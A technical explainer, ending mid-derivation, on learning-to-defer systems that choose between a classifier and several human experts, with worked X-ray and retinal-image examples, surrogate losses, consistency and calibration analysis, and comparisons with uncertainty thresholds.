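# Deferral policies that choose among several human experts

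## What does a system decide when several experts can take a case?

For each case, a deferral policy either lets an automated classifier decide or passes the case to a person. Researchers call training such a policy on data that include people's past answers *learning to defer*. They have tried it on medical images, offensive social media posts and photographs of galaxies. Much of the early work assumed that only one person was available. Hospitals and moderation teams employ several people, who differ in what they know and in the mistakes they make, so the policy also has to choose who gets the case.

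A chest X-ray reaches a hospital's reading queue. The hospital runs a classifier, from here on *the model*, that sorts films into four findings: normal, pneumonia, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and fluid around the lung. A thoracic radiologist, an emergency physician, and a lung physician can also read the film. The lung physician has usually examined the patient before the film arrives. Researchers call all three doctors *experts*, a term that covers anyone who can take a case, from a consultant to a paid annotator.

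The system decides whether a doctor should read the film and, if so, which doctor. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, treat the choice of doctor as no less important than the choice to defer. Whether to defer also depends on which doctor would read the film, because deferring makes sense only if that doctor is more likely to be right than the model.

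Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, trained a system of this kind on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They chose that collection because it includes each radiologist's own reading as well as a reference label that radiologists had reached by adjudication. The individual readings are needed to work out what each radiologist is good at.

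### The system's error

The case x consists of the film and anything else the model receives. Its correct label y is one of K classes. There are J experts, and expert j gives the answer m_j. In the example, K is 4 and J is 3. The model's answer is h(x). The deferral policy r(x) equals 0 when the model keeps the case and j when the case goes to expert j.

The policy uses only x, because it has to choose a reader before anyone has read the film, when the answers m_1, …, m_J are not yet available. The training data does include these answers, with every expert's answer and the correct label for each past case.

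The error of the whole system is then

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j 1{r(x) = j} · 1{m_j ≠ y} ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over cases. In each case, only the term for whoever decides it can be nonzero, and that term is 1 if the decision is wrong. L is therefore the share of cases that the system gets wrong. *System accuracy* is 1 − L, and *coverage* is the share of cases that the model decides itself.

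This count treats all mistakes alike. A hospital may well consider a missed lung collapse worse than a false alarm. It would then replace the zeros and ones with losses that reflect how bad each mistake is, and compare expected losses instead. The reasoning below would still hold.

### The optimal rule

Two kinds of probability determine the decision. *Model confidence*, c(x), is the probability of the most likely class for case x. *Expert accuracy*, α_j(x), is the probability that expert j is right on a case like x. For now, both are the true probabilities, as if calculated from unlimited records, although a working system can only estimate them.

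Fix one x and picture all the patients whose films look exactly like it. If the model keeps these films and answers with class k, it is wrong whenever the true class is something else. Its best answer is the most likely class, which leaves an error of 1 − c(x). If the films go to expert j, the error is 1 − α_j(x). That makes J + 1 possible errors, one for the model and one for each expert, and the best choice is the smallest:

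r*(x) = 0 if c(x) ≥ max_j α_j(x); otherwise r*(x) = the j with the largest α_j(x).

L is the average of these errors over all x, and the choice for one kind of film does not restrict the choice for another, so picking the smallest error at every x minimizes L. The resulting system accuracy is the average of the largest number on the list, E[ max(c(x), α_1(x), …, α_J(x)) ].

Verma and colleagues derive the rule differently. They first pick the expert with the lowest expected loss on the case, then compare her with the model as if she were the only expert. Their version defers when the expert and the model tie. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) leaves tied cases with the model, as above, which gives the same error.

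The derivation assumes that any expert can take any number of cases without penalty and that h can be any function. If the model has to come from a narrow family, such as those with straight-line boundaries, the best model for the system may be one that is less accurate on the cases the experts handle well and more accurate on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) make this point for a single expert in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

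Here is the rule at work on three films, with invented numbers.

| Film | Model, c(x) | Thoracic radiologist, α_1(x) | Emergency physician, α_2(x) | Lung physician, α_3(x) | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear pneumonia | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Model keeps it |
| 2. Possible lung collapse | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | Lung physician |
| 3. Blurred bedside film | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 | Model keeps it |

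Film 1 is easy for everyone, and the model is slightly better than the best doctor, so the model should keep it. Film 2 should go to the lung physician, which raises the chance of a correct reading from 0.62 to 0.88. If she is off duty, it should go to the radiologist, for a much smaller gain. If the radiologist is away too, the model should keep the film, because the emergency physician would do worse. The decision for film 2 depends on who is on duty, even though the film and the model stay the same.

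On film 3 the model should still decide, although it is barely better than a coin toss. Its low confidence is a reason to consider deferring, but the best doctor would be right only 44% of the time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a similar medical example. A model for detecting melanoma is poor at recognising the non-pigmented form of the disease, but the doctor who would take over is even less reliable, so passing the case on makes the outcome worse. The paper adds that when the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass cases on more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest.

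The emergency physician receives none of the three films, but including her does no harm, since adding a number to a list cannot lower the list's maximum. An extra expert therefore never makes the optimal rule worse. This guarantee holds only when the rule uses the true probabilities, and it does not extend to a rule learned from data.

In the table, the model's probabilities for the four findings on a given film must add up to one, because exactly one finding is correct. The doctors' accuracies don't have to, because all the doctors can be right at once, or all wrong. Their accuracies add up to 2.65 on film 1 and 1.16 on film 3. Montreuil and colleagues base their criticism of earlier training methods on this difference, since many of those methods put classes and experts on one shared scale.

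### Average accuracy and what the expert knows

Suppose the three films are equally common. The model is then right on 70% of them, the radiologist on 69%, the lung physician on 67% and the emergency physician on 63%. The optimal rule is right on (0.96 + 0.88 + 0.52)/3, or about 79%, so using the doctors improves accuracy even though each is less accurate than the model on average.

A system can also pick the wrong expert if it relies on average accuracy. If it compares the model's confidence on each film with the doctors' average accuracies, films 2 and 3 both go to the radiologist, who has the best average of the three. System accuracy is then (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.44)/3 = 70%, the same as the model achieves unaided. The lung physician, who is most useful to the system, never gets a film because her average doesn't show that she is very good at one thing. In general, the average of the highest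 accuracies on each case is at least as high as the highest average accuracy, and the gap grows as the experts' strengths diverge.

A doctor can beat c(x), which describes the best possible model, because c(x) limits only what anyone can learn from x. Take 100 patients whose films are identical to film 2, of whom 62 have a collapsed lung. A model that receives only the film has to give all 100 the same answer, so it can be right about at most 62 of them, even with more training data or a larger network. The lung physician has listened to these patients breathe, and she can tell many of them apart.

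Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this idea into a test. Identical films are rare, so they look for groups of patients within which no model from a chosen class can usefully predict the outcome. They then check whether the doctor's judgment still varies with the outcome inside each group. If it does, the doctor is contributing something those models lack. This may be information missing from the data, or a way of reading the data that the models have not learned for lack of training examples or computing power.

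Alur and colleagues found that people diagnosing lung collapse from X-rays did not outperform the algorithms on average, but human judgment still improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. Their method could identify those patients in advance. The 30% figure is not directly the share of cases to defer, because the method uses the human judgment to make a new prediction rather than handing the decision to a person. The result does show that a second reader can be worth having for many patients even when people are no better than the algorithm on average.

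The expert's bedside examination is not part of x, so neither the policy nor the model has access to it. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, conclude that in most cases nobody can build an accurate imitation of the expert from x, and that the realistic aim is to recognise the cases on which she is likely to do better than the model. α_j(x) expresses only her chance of being right as judged from the film alone, averaged over whatever she may find at the bedside.

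### Surrogate loss, consistency and calibration

The optimal rule depends on c(x) and α_j(x), so a real system must learn them, or at least learn which is largest, from past cases. Training the model and the policy to minimize the number of errors on those cases doesn't work, because training makes small adjustments in the direction that lowers the error, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose there are only two possible findings and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.10. Raising that to 0.45 improves the model, but its answer is still wrong, so the case still counts as one error.

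Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the error count. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. In the example, this loss falls from 2.30 to 0.80 as the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and each small increase in the probability lowers it.

Minimising a surrogate loss, which stands in for the system's error, can produce a suboptimal policy. A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, produces the optimal policy. The formal definition that Verma and colleagues use requires the system's error to approach the lowest possible error as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, whatever the distribution of cases.

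Verma and colleagues argue that the loss Hemmer and colleagues used lacks this property, and a small calculation shows how that can happen. The loss is computed on a weighted blend of the model's probabilities and the experts' answers, and after training the case goes to whoever has the largest weight. Suppose two findings are equally likely on a set of films, so the model is right half the time, and a single expert is right 60% of the time whichever finding is correct. The expert should get these films. If her weight is w, the blend gives the correct finding a probability of w + (1 − w)/2 when she is right. The loss is lowest when this probability equals her accuracy of 0.6, so w = 0.2. The model then has a weight of 0.8 and gets every film. Although training has minimized the loss, the system is right 50% of the time when it could have been right 60% of the time.

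Mozannar and Sontag's loss avoids the mistake by treating "defer" as one more class beside the two findings. When the loss is minimized on the same films, each finding has a probability of 0.31 and deferral has 0.38, in the proportions 0.5 to 0.5 to 0.6. Deferral has the highest probability, so the expert gets the films.

Consistency is a fairly weak guarantee because it holds only with unlimited data, which no one has. Montreuil and colleagues stress that it does not determine how a loss distributes its corrections across cases during training, and they trace several failures of consistent losses to this.

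An estimate of an expert's accuracy is *calibrated* if it matches the expert's observed accuracy. Among all the films for which the system puts the lung physician's chance of being right at 0.70, she should be right on 70%. Suppose she is right on only 55% of them, and the model's confidence on these films is 0.62. The system hands them to her because 0.70 is more than 0.62, and it loses seven percentage points of accuracy on them. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average size of the gap between estimated and observed accuracy. If half the films carry an estimate of 0.70 against an observed 0.55, and the other half an estimate of 0.90 against an observed 0.85, the ECE is (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10.

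A good policy needs estimates that are accurate and that differ between cases where an expert's ability differs, so a low ECE is not enough by itself. For example, a system could assign the lung physician her average of 0.67 on every film. Over the three films in the table, that estimate is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it does not help decide which film she should read.

### From the reject option to several experts

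The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow studied it in work on character recognition. In 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. This approach gives every rejected case a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% confident, regardless of who takes the rejected case. Nalisnick, in *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)*, identifies this neglect of the expert's knowledge as the flaw in a constant threshold. Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the loss of the actual decision-maker, though they simulated the decision-makers in their work. They showed that the older reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag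 gave the first consistent surrogate loss for problems with more than two classes, still for one expert. Keswani and colleagues moved to several experts in 2021, each with their own field and biases, and allowed the system to consult a committee. They tested it on simulated experts and on labels they collected from crowdworkers. Hemmer and colleagues had the system choose a single team member for each case and trained the model to compensate for the experts' weaknesses. In 2023 Verma and colleagues supplied the first consistent losses for several experts. One extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss, and the other uses a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class and each expert.

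## Can one uncertainty threshold choose among experts?

The simplest deferral policy keeps Chow's design. The system computes one uncertainty score for each case and sends people every case whose score is above a threshold. *Before the Clinic* (2025), which proposes design principles for healthcare AI, describes such a policy, with clinicians helping to set the threshold.

The threshold separates the cases the model handles from those it defers. If the hospital has one expert, all the deferred cases go to her. If it has three, someone still has to divide those cases among them, and the uncertainty score contains no information about which expert would do well on which case.

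A better uncertainty score would still not show which expert to choose. A Bayesian neural network, for example, learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Networks drawn from that range make different predictions for some films, and the amount of variation can serve as the uncertainty score. This score may predict the model's mistakes better than ordinary confidence does, but the network was trained on films and correct labels, not on experts' answers. Suppose two hospitals have the same patients and the same network, but Dr A is good at fractures and Dr B at lung nodules in the first, and the reverse is true in the second. Deferred fracture films should then go to Dr A in the first hospital and Dr B in the second, but a rule that uses only the score would make the same assignments in both because every film has the same score.

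### Two readers with opposite strengths

Suppose a model checks each film for either a rib fracture or a lung nodule, and the referral form, which is part of x, specifies which. Half the films are checked for fractures and half for nodules, and the model's confidence is 0.70 on all of them. Reader A is right on 92% of the fracture films and 65% of the nodule films, while Reader B is right on 68% and 90%, respectively.

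Because every film has the same score, a threshold can only keep them all or defer them all. Keeping them all gives a system accuracy of 70%. Deferring them all to reader B, who is slightly better on average, gives 79%. Sending fracture films to reader A and nodule films to reader B gives 91%. That 12-point gain depends on a line of the referral form, which the policy discards when it reduces each film to a single score.

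The example can also include a third kind of film, blurred because the patient moved. Model confidence on these films is 0.60, and both readers are right only half the time, so deferring them lowers accuracy. If blurred films make up 20% of the total, and fracture and nodule films 40% each, a threshold of 0.65 defers the blurred films and keeps all the fracture and nodule films, where one of the readers would have helped. System accuracy is then 66%, compared with 68% for the model alone.

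### Errors of when and errors of whom

A policy can fall short of the optimal rule by deferring the wrong cases or by sending them to the wrong people. Write α*(x) for the accuracy of the best expert on case x, that is, the largest α_j(x). The accuracy that a policy r loses against the optimal rule is the sum of these two averages:

when = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · max(α*(x) − c(x), 0) + 1{r(x) ≠ 0} · max(c(x) − α*(x), 0) ]

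whom = E[ 1{r(x) ≠ 0} · (α*(x) − α_r(x)(x)) ]

Here α_r(x)(x) is the accuracy of the reader who gets the case. If the policy keeps a film, it loses whatever accuracy the best expert would have added. If it defers a film, the loss has two parts. The first is the drop in accuracy from the model to the best expert, which counts only if the model was better and belongs to *when*. The second is the drop from the best expert to the chosen reader, which belongs to *whom*.

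With a single expert, the *whom* part is always zero. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the remaining part for cascades, in which a small model passes some cases to a larger and more expensive one. Each wrong decision increases the expected loss by the difference between the two models' chances of error, adjusted for any charge for using the larger model, so mistakes on close calls add little.

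Without the blurred films, keeping every film loses 21 percentage points, all from errors about *when* to defer, and sending every film to B loses 12, all from errors about *whom* to defer to. With the blurred films included, the losses in percentage points are as follows.

| Policy | System accuracy | Lost on *when* | Lost on *whom* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every film | 68.0% | 16.8 | 0 |
| Defer films with confidence below 0.65 | 66.0% | 18.8 | 0 |
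| Defer every film to reader B | 73.2% | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| Keep films at 0.60, defer films at 0.70 to reader B | 75.2% | 0 | 9.6 |
| Optimal rule | 84.8% | 0 | 0 |

Of the policies that defer every film below some confidence threshold, the best defers all films to B. Reversing the threshold, so that the less certain films stay with the model, corrects every decision about when to defer but still leaves the system 9.6 points short. A more accurate estimate of the model's confidence could not recover those points, because the confidence in the example is already exact.

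The split measures the decision to defer (*when*) against the best reader available. Sending a fracture film to B while A is available is a *whom* error of 24 points, even though the model would also have done slightly better than B. If A is off duty, the same assignment is a *when* error of 2 points, because the film should have stayed with the model.

### When a threshold is enough

A single threshold on the model's confidence can reproduce the optimal rule if one expert is the best choice on every case worth deferring, and if her accuracy exceeds the model's confidence on every case below some level and on no case at or above it. The policy then sends every case below that level to her.

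Readers A and B do not meet the requirement of one best expert. The blurred films do not meet the requirement of a single change of sign, because the best reader is 10 points behind the model at a confidence of 0.60 and at least 20 points ahead at 0.70.

Both requirements hold if the hospital has one expert who is equally good at everything, the situation Chow's fixed penalty describes. If she is right on 85% of films of every kind, the threshold should be 0.85. Jitkrittum and colleagues say the simplest case in which the model's confidence suffices is when the second decision-maker has constant accuracy. They also prove a more general condition, which is that sorting the cases by the model's confidence must give the same order as sorting them by the model's advantage over the second decision-maker.

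That condition is stricter than a single change of sign because it makes the threshold optimal for any number of deferrals. Suppose three kinds of case are equally common, with model confidence of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95, and a single expert is right on 60%, 90% and 90% of them, respectively. A threshold at 0.80 is optimal if she can take every case below it. If she has time for only a third of all cases, a lower threshold sends her the cases at 0.50, where she adds 10 percentage points, instead of those at 0.60, where she would add 30.

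A threshold on the right quantity avoids these problems. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for a fixed model and one human, the best policy applies a threshold to the difference between the model's loss and the human's loss on each case. With J experts there are J such differences, and computing each one requires an estimate of how well that expert would do on the case.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral without such an estimate, using classifiers in place of the experts. A small model trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, could pass images to a larger model. They trained the larger model on every photograph from the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the rest. When they included all the rest, using the larger model's confidence as well improved little on a threshold on the small model's confidence alone. When they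 included only 4% or 2%, the larger model became a dog specialist, and the threshold policy sent it photographs of other things. A rule that compared the two models' confidence did much better by deferring mainly photographs of dogs.

That rule had to run the specialist on every image before deciding whether to defer, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, when the second would do better. This network also beat the threshold with the dog specialist, especially when the system deferred few images. The specialist's own confidence was an unreliable guide, because a classifier trained only on dogs can be highly confident about a photo of something else.

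### Several thresholds on one score

A hospital could divide the model's confidence scale into more than two bands, sending the hardest films to a consultant and moderately hard ones to a junior doctor. This works if each doctor's accuracy depends only on the model's confidence. Suppose the consultant is right on 90% of films at every confidence level, and the junior doctor's accuracy is 0.65 + 0.25c(x), so she is more accurate when the model is more confident. The consultant is then at least as accurate as the junior doctor on every film. If readings cost nothing, the hospital needs only one threshold, at 0.90, and the consultant reads every film below it.

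Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that no real team can send everything to its best member. So suppose the hospital adds a penalty of 0.05 of an error for each reading by the junior doctor and 0.15 for each reading by the consultant. After the penalty, the consultant scores 0.75 on every film and the junior doctor scores 0.60 + 0.25c(x). Their scores are equal at a confidence of 0.60, and the junior doctor's score equals the model's at 0.80. The best policy sends films below 0.60 to the consultant, sends films from 0.60 to 0.80 to the junior doctor, and leaves the rest to the model. Penalties of this kind act as a separate threshold for each expert.

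In general, thresholds on a score are enough if, for each score, the same decision-maker is best on every case with that score. The seniority ladder meets this condition at every level of confidence. Readers A and B do not meet it at 0.70, where A is best on some films and B on others. Adding more cut points would not help, because thresholds cannot separate films with the same score.

A single confidence threshold could separate the two kinds of film by luck. If confidence always fell between 0.65 and 0.69 on fracture films and between 0.71 and 0.75 on nodule films, a threshold of 0.70 would send each film to the right specialist. But nothing in the design of the score keeps the two ranges apart, and retraining the model could merge them. A policy that depends on the kind of film should use the kind of film directly. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) do something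 similar without training a policy. They take the labels that remain plausible given the model's output and look up each expert's record of errors on only those labels.

### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

A confidence of 0.55 can have different causes. Suppose a patient has a film taken an hour after a fall, before a hairline fracture would show. The film looks the same with or without the fracture, so a radiologist who has only that film can't tell any better than the model. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. Now suppose the film shows a type of metal implant that never appeared in the training data. The model's uncertainty is *epistemic* because it comes from not having learned about such implants, and a surgeon who fits them every week may find the film easy to read. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty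 as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as a reducible lack of knowledge.

A Bayesian neural network can help. On the early film, every network sampled from its distribution over weights might give the likelier answer a probability of 0.55. On the implant film, half might give that answer 0.95 and half 0.15. Both averages are 0.55, but the spread is much larger for the implant film. A policy that defers when the spread is large would be less likely to send people films that nobody can read. This reduces the loss on *when*, but the spread does not identify the surgeon as the person to ask.

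Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on who has which information, as with the lung physician's bedside examination. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) contains a small artificial example with two yes-or-no features and four classes. The model receives one feature and the human the other, but both features are needed to determine the class reliably. If each combination of features has its own class and all four are equally common, the model and the human are each right half the time. Deferring then gains nothing, while combining the two features would give the right answer every time. Conversely, the available experts may be unable to reduce epistemic uncertainty, as when the model hands over the film but no one on the staff has seen the implant either.

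Jitkrittum and colleagues deliberately created uncertainty that deferring could not resolve. They gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and trained both models of a cascade on them. The small model had low confidence on the affected classes, so the threshold policy passed those images to the larger model, which did equally badly. The rules trained to predict the larger model's advantage left such images with the small model and deferred others instead. The same happened on a photograph collection with real labelling errors.

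*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into the score by giving more weight to the labels on which the expert's loss is small. It then applies a threshold like Chow's. A case with two plausible labels therefore counts as a good one to defer only if the expert tends to get those labels right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software agents built on language models. Looking up documents cannot settle what a user meant by an ambiguous request, and asking the user for facts she may not know wastes a question.

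Clinicians appear to find the distinction meaningful even without its technical names. In a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 59.8% said the two kinds of case called for fundamentally different reviews, and 22.7% would have treated both alike. When the uncertainty came from the case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. When it came from the limits of the model, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted abstention. These are stated preferences about scenarios, and they do not show that either response improves prescribing.

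### The case for thresholds

An uncertainty threshold requires no labels from experts, because any classifier that outputs probabilities already supplies a score. The hospital can also change the share of deferred cases without retraining anything. Alves and colleagues complain that learning to defer to several experts usually requires every expert's answer on every training case, which can be expensive or impossible to collect. The right threshold still depends on how good the experts are, so the hospital has to know roughly whether they are right 75% or 95% of the time.

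Dividing cases by a plain score can also produce fewer errors than either people or the model alone. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used doctors' actual grades of retinal photographs taken to screen for eye damage from diabetes. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the model alone on about 4%. Dividing the images between them could lower the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because the effort doctors saved went into extra readings of the images they still graded.

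Raghu and colleagues first ranked the images by m(1 − m), where m is the model's output for "this patient needs a specialist", so uncertainty was highest at m = 0.5. This ranking alone beat both full automation and having doctors read every image. It also picked out 35% of the images on which the model made no errors. Ranking by predicted doctor error minus predicted model error raised that share to 44% and gave lower error overall. They drew the doctors' grades at random from those available for each image, treating the doctors as interchangeable, so the experiment measures only the value of deciding *when* to defer.

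Uncertainty thresholds have even beaten learned deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared five uncertainty scores with two learned methods on 101,442 retinal images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the system defers more, and it did with plain model confidence, a Bayesian network, and SWAG, which samples plausible weights with less computation. With the learned methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell, starting at about 15% deferral for one and about 40% for the other. One of them had learned to defer mostly glaucoma images, whether or not the model classified them correctly.

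When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise or blur to the images, SWAG was the most robust. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to produce varying answers, deferred the wrong images throughout. The Bayesian network's scores were so close together that a tiny change in the threshold could make the system go from deferring few images to deferring all of them.

This is good evidence that a threshold can find the model's likely errors, but it is only weak evidence against learning from experts, because Wundram and Baumgartner scored only the images that the model kept and used no expert's answers in training or evaluation. The learned methods therefore could not use the information that distinguishes learning to defer from rejection, and the results don't help decide which of several experts should get an image.

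Noisy estimates of expert accuracy can also make deferral less accurate. Suppose a senior reader is right on 84% of films and a junior reader on 80%, for each of ten kinds of film. The hospital does not know these figures, so it has both readers grade ten films of each kind and sends each kind to whoever scored higher, tossing a coin for ties. If their mistakes are independent, it picks the junior reader for a given kind about 41% of the time, and expected accuracy on deferred films is 82.4%. If it instead pools all 100 films and chooses one reader for everything, it picks the junior reader about 23% of the time, and expected accuracy is 83.1%. Always choosing the senior reader would give 84% without a test.

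Readers A and B, however, have such different specialties that routing films by type beats sending them all to B unless the hospital sends about 49% of the films to the wrong reader. Ten graded films of each type would usually be enough to avoid that.

The same weakness appeared in the dog experiments. When Jitkrittum and colleagues trained the larger model on 8% of the other photographs, so that its strengths were harder to predict, one of the learned deferral rules did well on its training images but not on new ones. That rule used a tiny network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. If a rule can learn no pattern in where the second decision-maker succeeds, the best it can do is predict the same average accuracy for every case, which reduces it to a threshold on the model's confidence.

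## How is a policy trained to choose among experts?

A hospital doesn't know the probabilities that the optimal rule compares, so it has to learn a policy from past films and the doctors' answers to them. The standard method turns the choice into a classification problem with a few extra classes.

### Experts as extra classes

An ordinary classifier computes K class scores, s_1, …, s_K, for a film and answers with the class that has the highest score. To include J experts, the designers add J outputs with scores d_1, …, d_J, where d_j is the score for "defer to expert j". The model then finds the highest of all K + J scores and either answers with that class or sends the film to that expert.

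Mozannar and Sontag devised this reduction for one expert. It needs only an extra output and a different loss, so it adds almost no computation to training. They derived the loss by assigning a penalty to every possible action. On a past film, the penalty is 0 for answering with the correct class and 1 for any other class. Deferring has a penalty of 0 if the expert's recorded answer was right and 1 if it was wrong. Training should raise the scores of the actions with zero penalty. An ordinary classifier has one such action per film, but with J experts there can be as many as J + 1, because any number of the experts may have been right.

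### The softmax and one-vs-all losses

Verma and colleagues extended the reduction to several experts with two different losses. The softmax loss converts the K + J scores into shares that add up to one. Each share is the exponential of a score divided by the total, Z:

Z = Σ_k exp(s_k) + Σ_j exp(d_j)

softmax loss = −log(exp(s_y)/Z) − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log(exp(d_j)/Z)

The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the share of the correct class y rises. The sum adds a similar term for every expert who was right. An expert who was wrong has no term, but her score is part of Z, so lowering her score increases the other shares.

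The one-vs-all (OvA) loss treats each score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is this pneumonia?" or "Will expert j be right?" It uses the logistic loss φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is close to zero when z is large and positive and grows steadily as z becomes more negative.

OvA loss = φ(s_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−s_k) + Σ_j [1{m_j = y} · φ(d_j) + 1{m_j ≠ y} · φ(−d_j)]

The first term of the loss falls as the score of the correct class rises, and the second falls as the scores of the other classes drop. The last sum falls as scores rise for experts who were right and drop for experts who were wrong.

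Both losses record only whether an expert was right. If an X-ray shows pneumonia, a doctor who diagnoses fluid around the lung counts the same as one who calls the X-ray normal.

### One training case

Suppose there are three findings (normal, pneumonia and fluid) and two experts. The film shows pneumonia, expert A said so, and expert B did not. At the start of training all five scores are zero.

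Under the softmax loss, each option has a share of 1/5. The correct class and expert A each contribute −ln(1/5), for a total of 2 ln 5, or about 3.22. Under the OvA loss, each of the five questions contributes ln 2, whatever its answer, for a total of 5 ln 2, or about 3.47. The two totals are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which loss is better.

Training then moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss. For a step of size 1, the changes are as follows.

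| Score | Change under softmax loss | Change under OvA loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (correct) | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Normal | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Fluid | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Expert A (right) | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Expert B (wrong) | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Both losses move the scores in the same directions, but the size of the softmax changes depends on how many experts were right. If B had also recognised the pneumonia, the softmax loss would have raised the pneumonia score by 0.4 instead of 0.6, while the OvA loss would still have raised it by 0.5. With many good experts, these smaller softmax increases can leave the classifier undertrained.

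The softmax loss on this film also never falls below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, because pneumonia and expert A cannot both have a share of 1. The loss is lowest when each has a share of one half. The OvA loss can get arbitrarily close to zero because the five questions are answered separately.

### Why both losses are consistent

Consistency concerns the average over many cases that look the same. Write η_k for the probability that the correct class is k. Averaged over such cases, the softmax loss is a sum of negative log shares, in which class k has weight η_k and expert j has weight α_j(x). A sum of this kind is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The class weights add up to 1, so the shares at the minimum are

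class k: η_k / (1 + Σ_j α_j(x))  expert j: α_j(x) / (1 + Σ_j α_j(x))

Every share has the same denominator, so the model or expert most likely to be right has the largest share. On the film with a possible lung collapse, the model's confidence was 0.62 and the doctors' accuracies were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.88. The denominator is 3.16, and the shares are 0.20 for the model's best class, 0.22 for the radiologist, 0.18 for the emergency physician and 0.28 for the lung physician. The policy therefore sends the film to the lung physician, who is the most likely to be right.

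For the OvA loss, the average splits into K + J separate minimization problems. The problem for expert j is to minimize α_j(x) · φ(d_j) + (1 − α_j(x)) · φ(−d_j), which is lowest when 1/(1 + exp(−d_j)) equals α_j(x). Each score then corresponds to a probability, 0.88 for the lung physician and 0.62 for the model's best class, and the highest score again identifies the best decision-maker. How each loss represents these probabilities also affects their calibration in practice.

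### The earlier mixture model

In the weighted blend that Hemmer and colleagues used, the model has the weight w_0 and the experts have the weights w_1, …, w_J, with all J + 1 weights adding up to one. The blend gives the correct label the probability

w_0 · p(y | x) + Σ_j w_j · 1{m_j = y}

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that label. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the blend.

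Verma and colleagues argue that this loss is inconsistent, using an example with two possible labels and an expert who is always right. They claim that the loss can be close to its minimum while the model has slightly more weight than the expert and so keeps the case. Their proof has a gap, because one label becomes rarer as the loss approaches its minimum, whereas their definition of consistency requires a fixed distribution. If both labels keep a fixed chance of occurring, the loss reaches zero only when the expert has all the weight, and the case then goes to her.

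The conclusion still holds, as the earlier example of an expert with an accuracy of 60% showed. If her accuracy in that example is α, where α is at least 0.5, the loss is lowest when her weight is 2α − 1. Her weight exceeds the model's only if α is above 0.75, although the optimal rule sends her the films as soon as α is above 0.5. Her weight stays low because, on the films she gets wrong, the correct label gets all its probability from the model's part of the blend, and the logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is very small. The best weights for blending answers therefore don't reliably show who should decide alone.

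### Costs and limited networks

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) derives a family of losses that includes the softmax loss. Each expert j has a cost c_j between 0 and 1, which may depend on the case and its correct label. The system's loss is c_j if expert j gets the case. If the model keeps the case, the loss is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong.

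They first count every deferral as a wrong label, which costs 1, and then subtract 1 − c_j for the expert who gets the case, which leaves c_j. Replacing each count by a smooth loss ℓ gives

L = ℓ_y + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ_j

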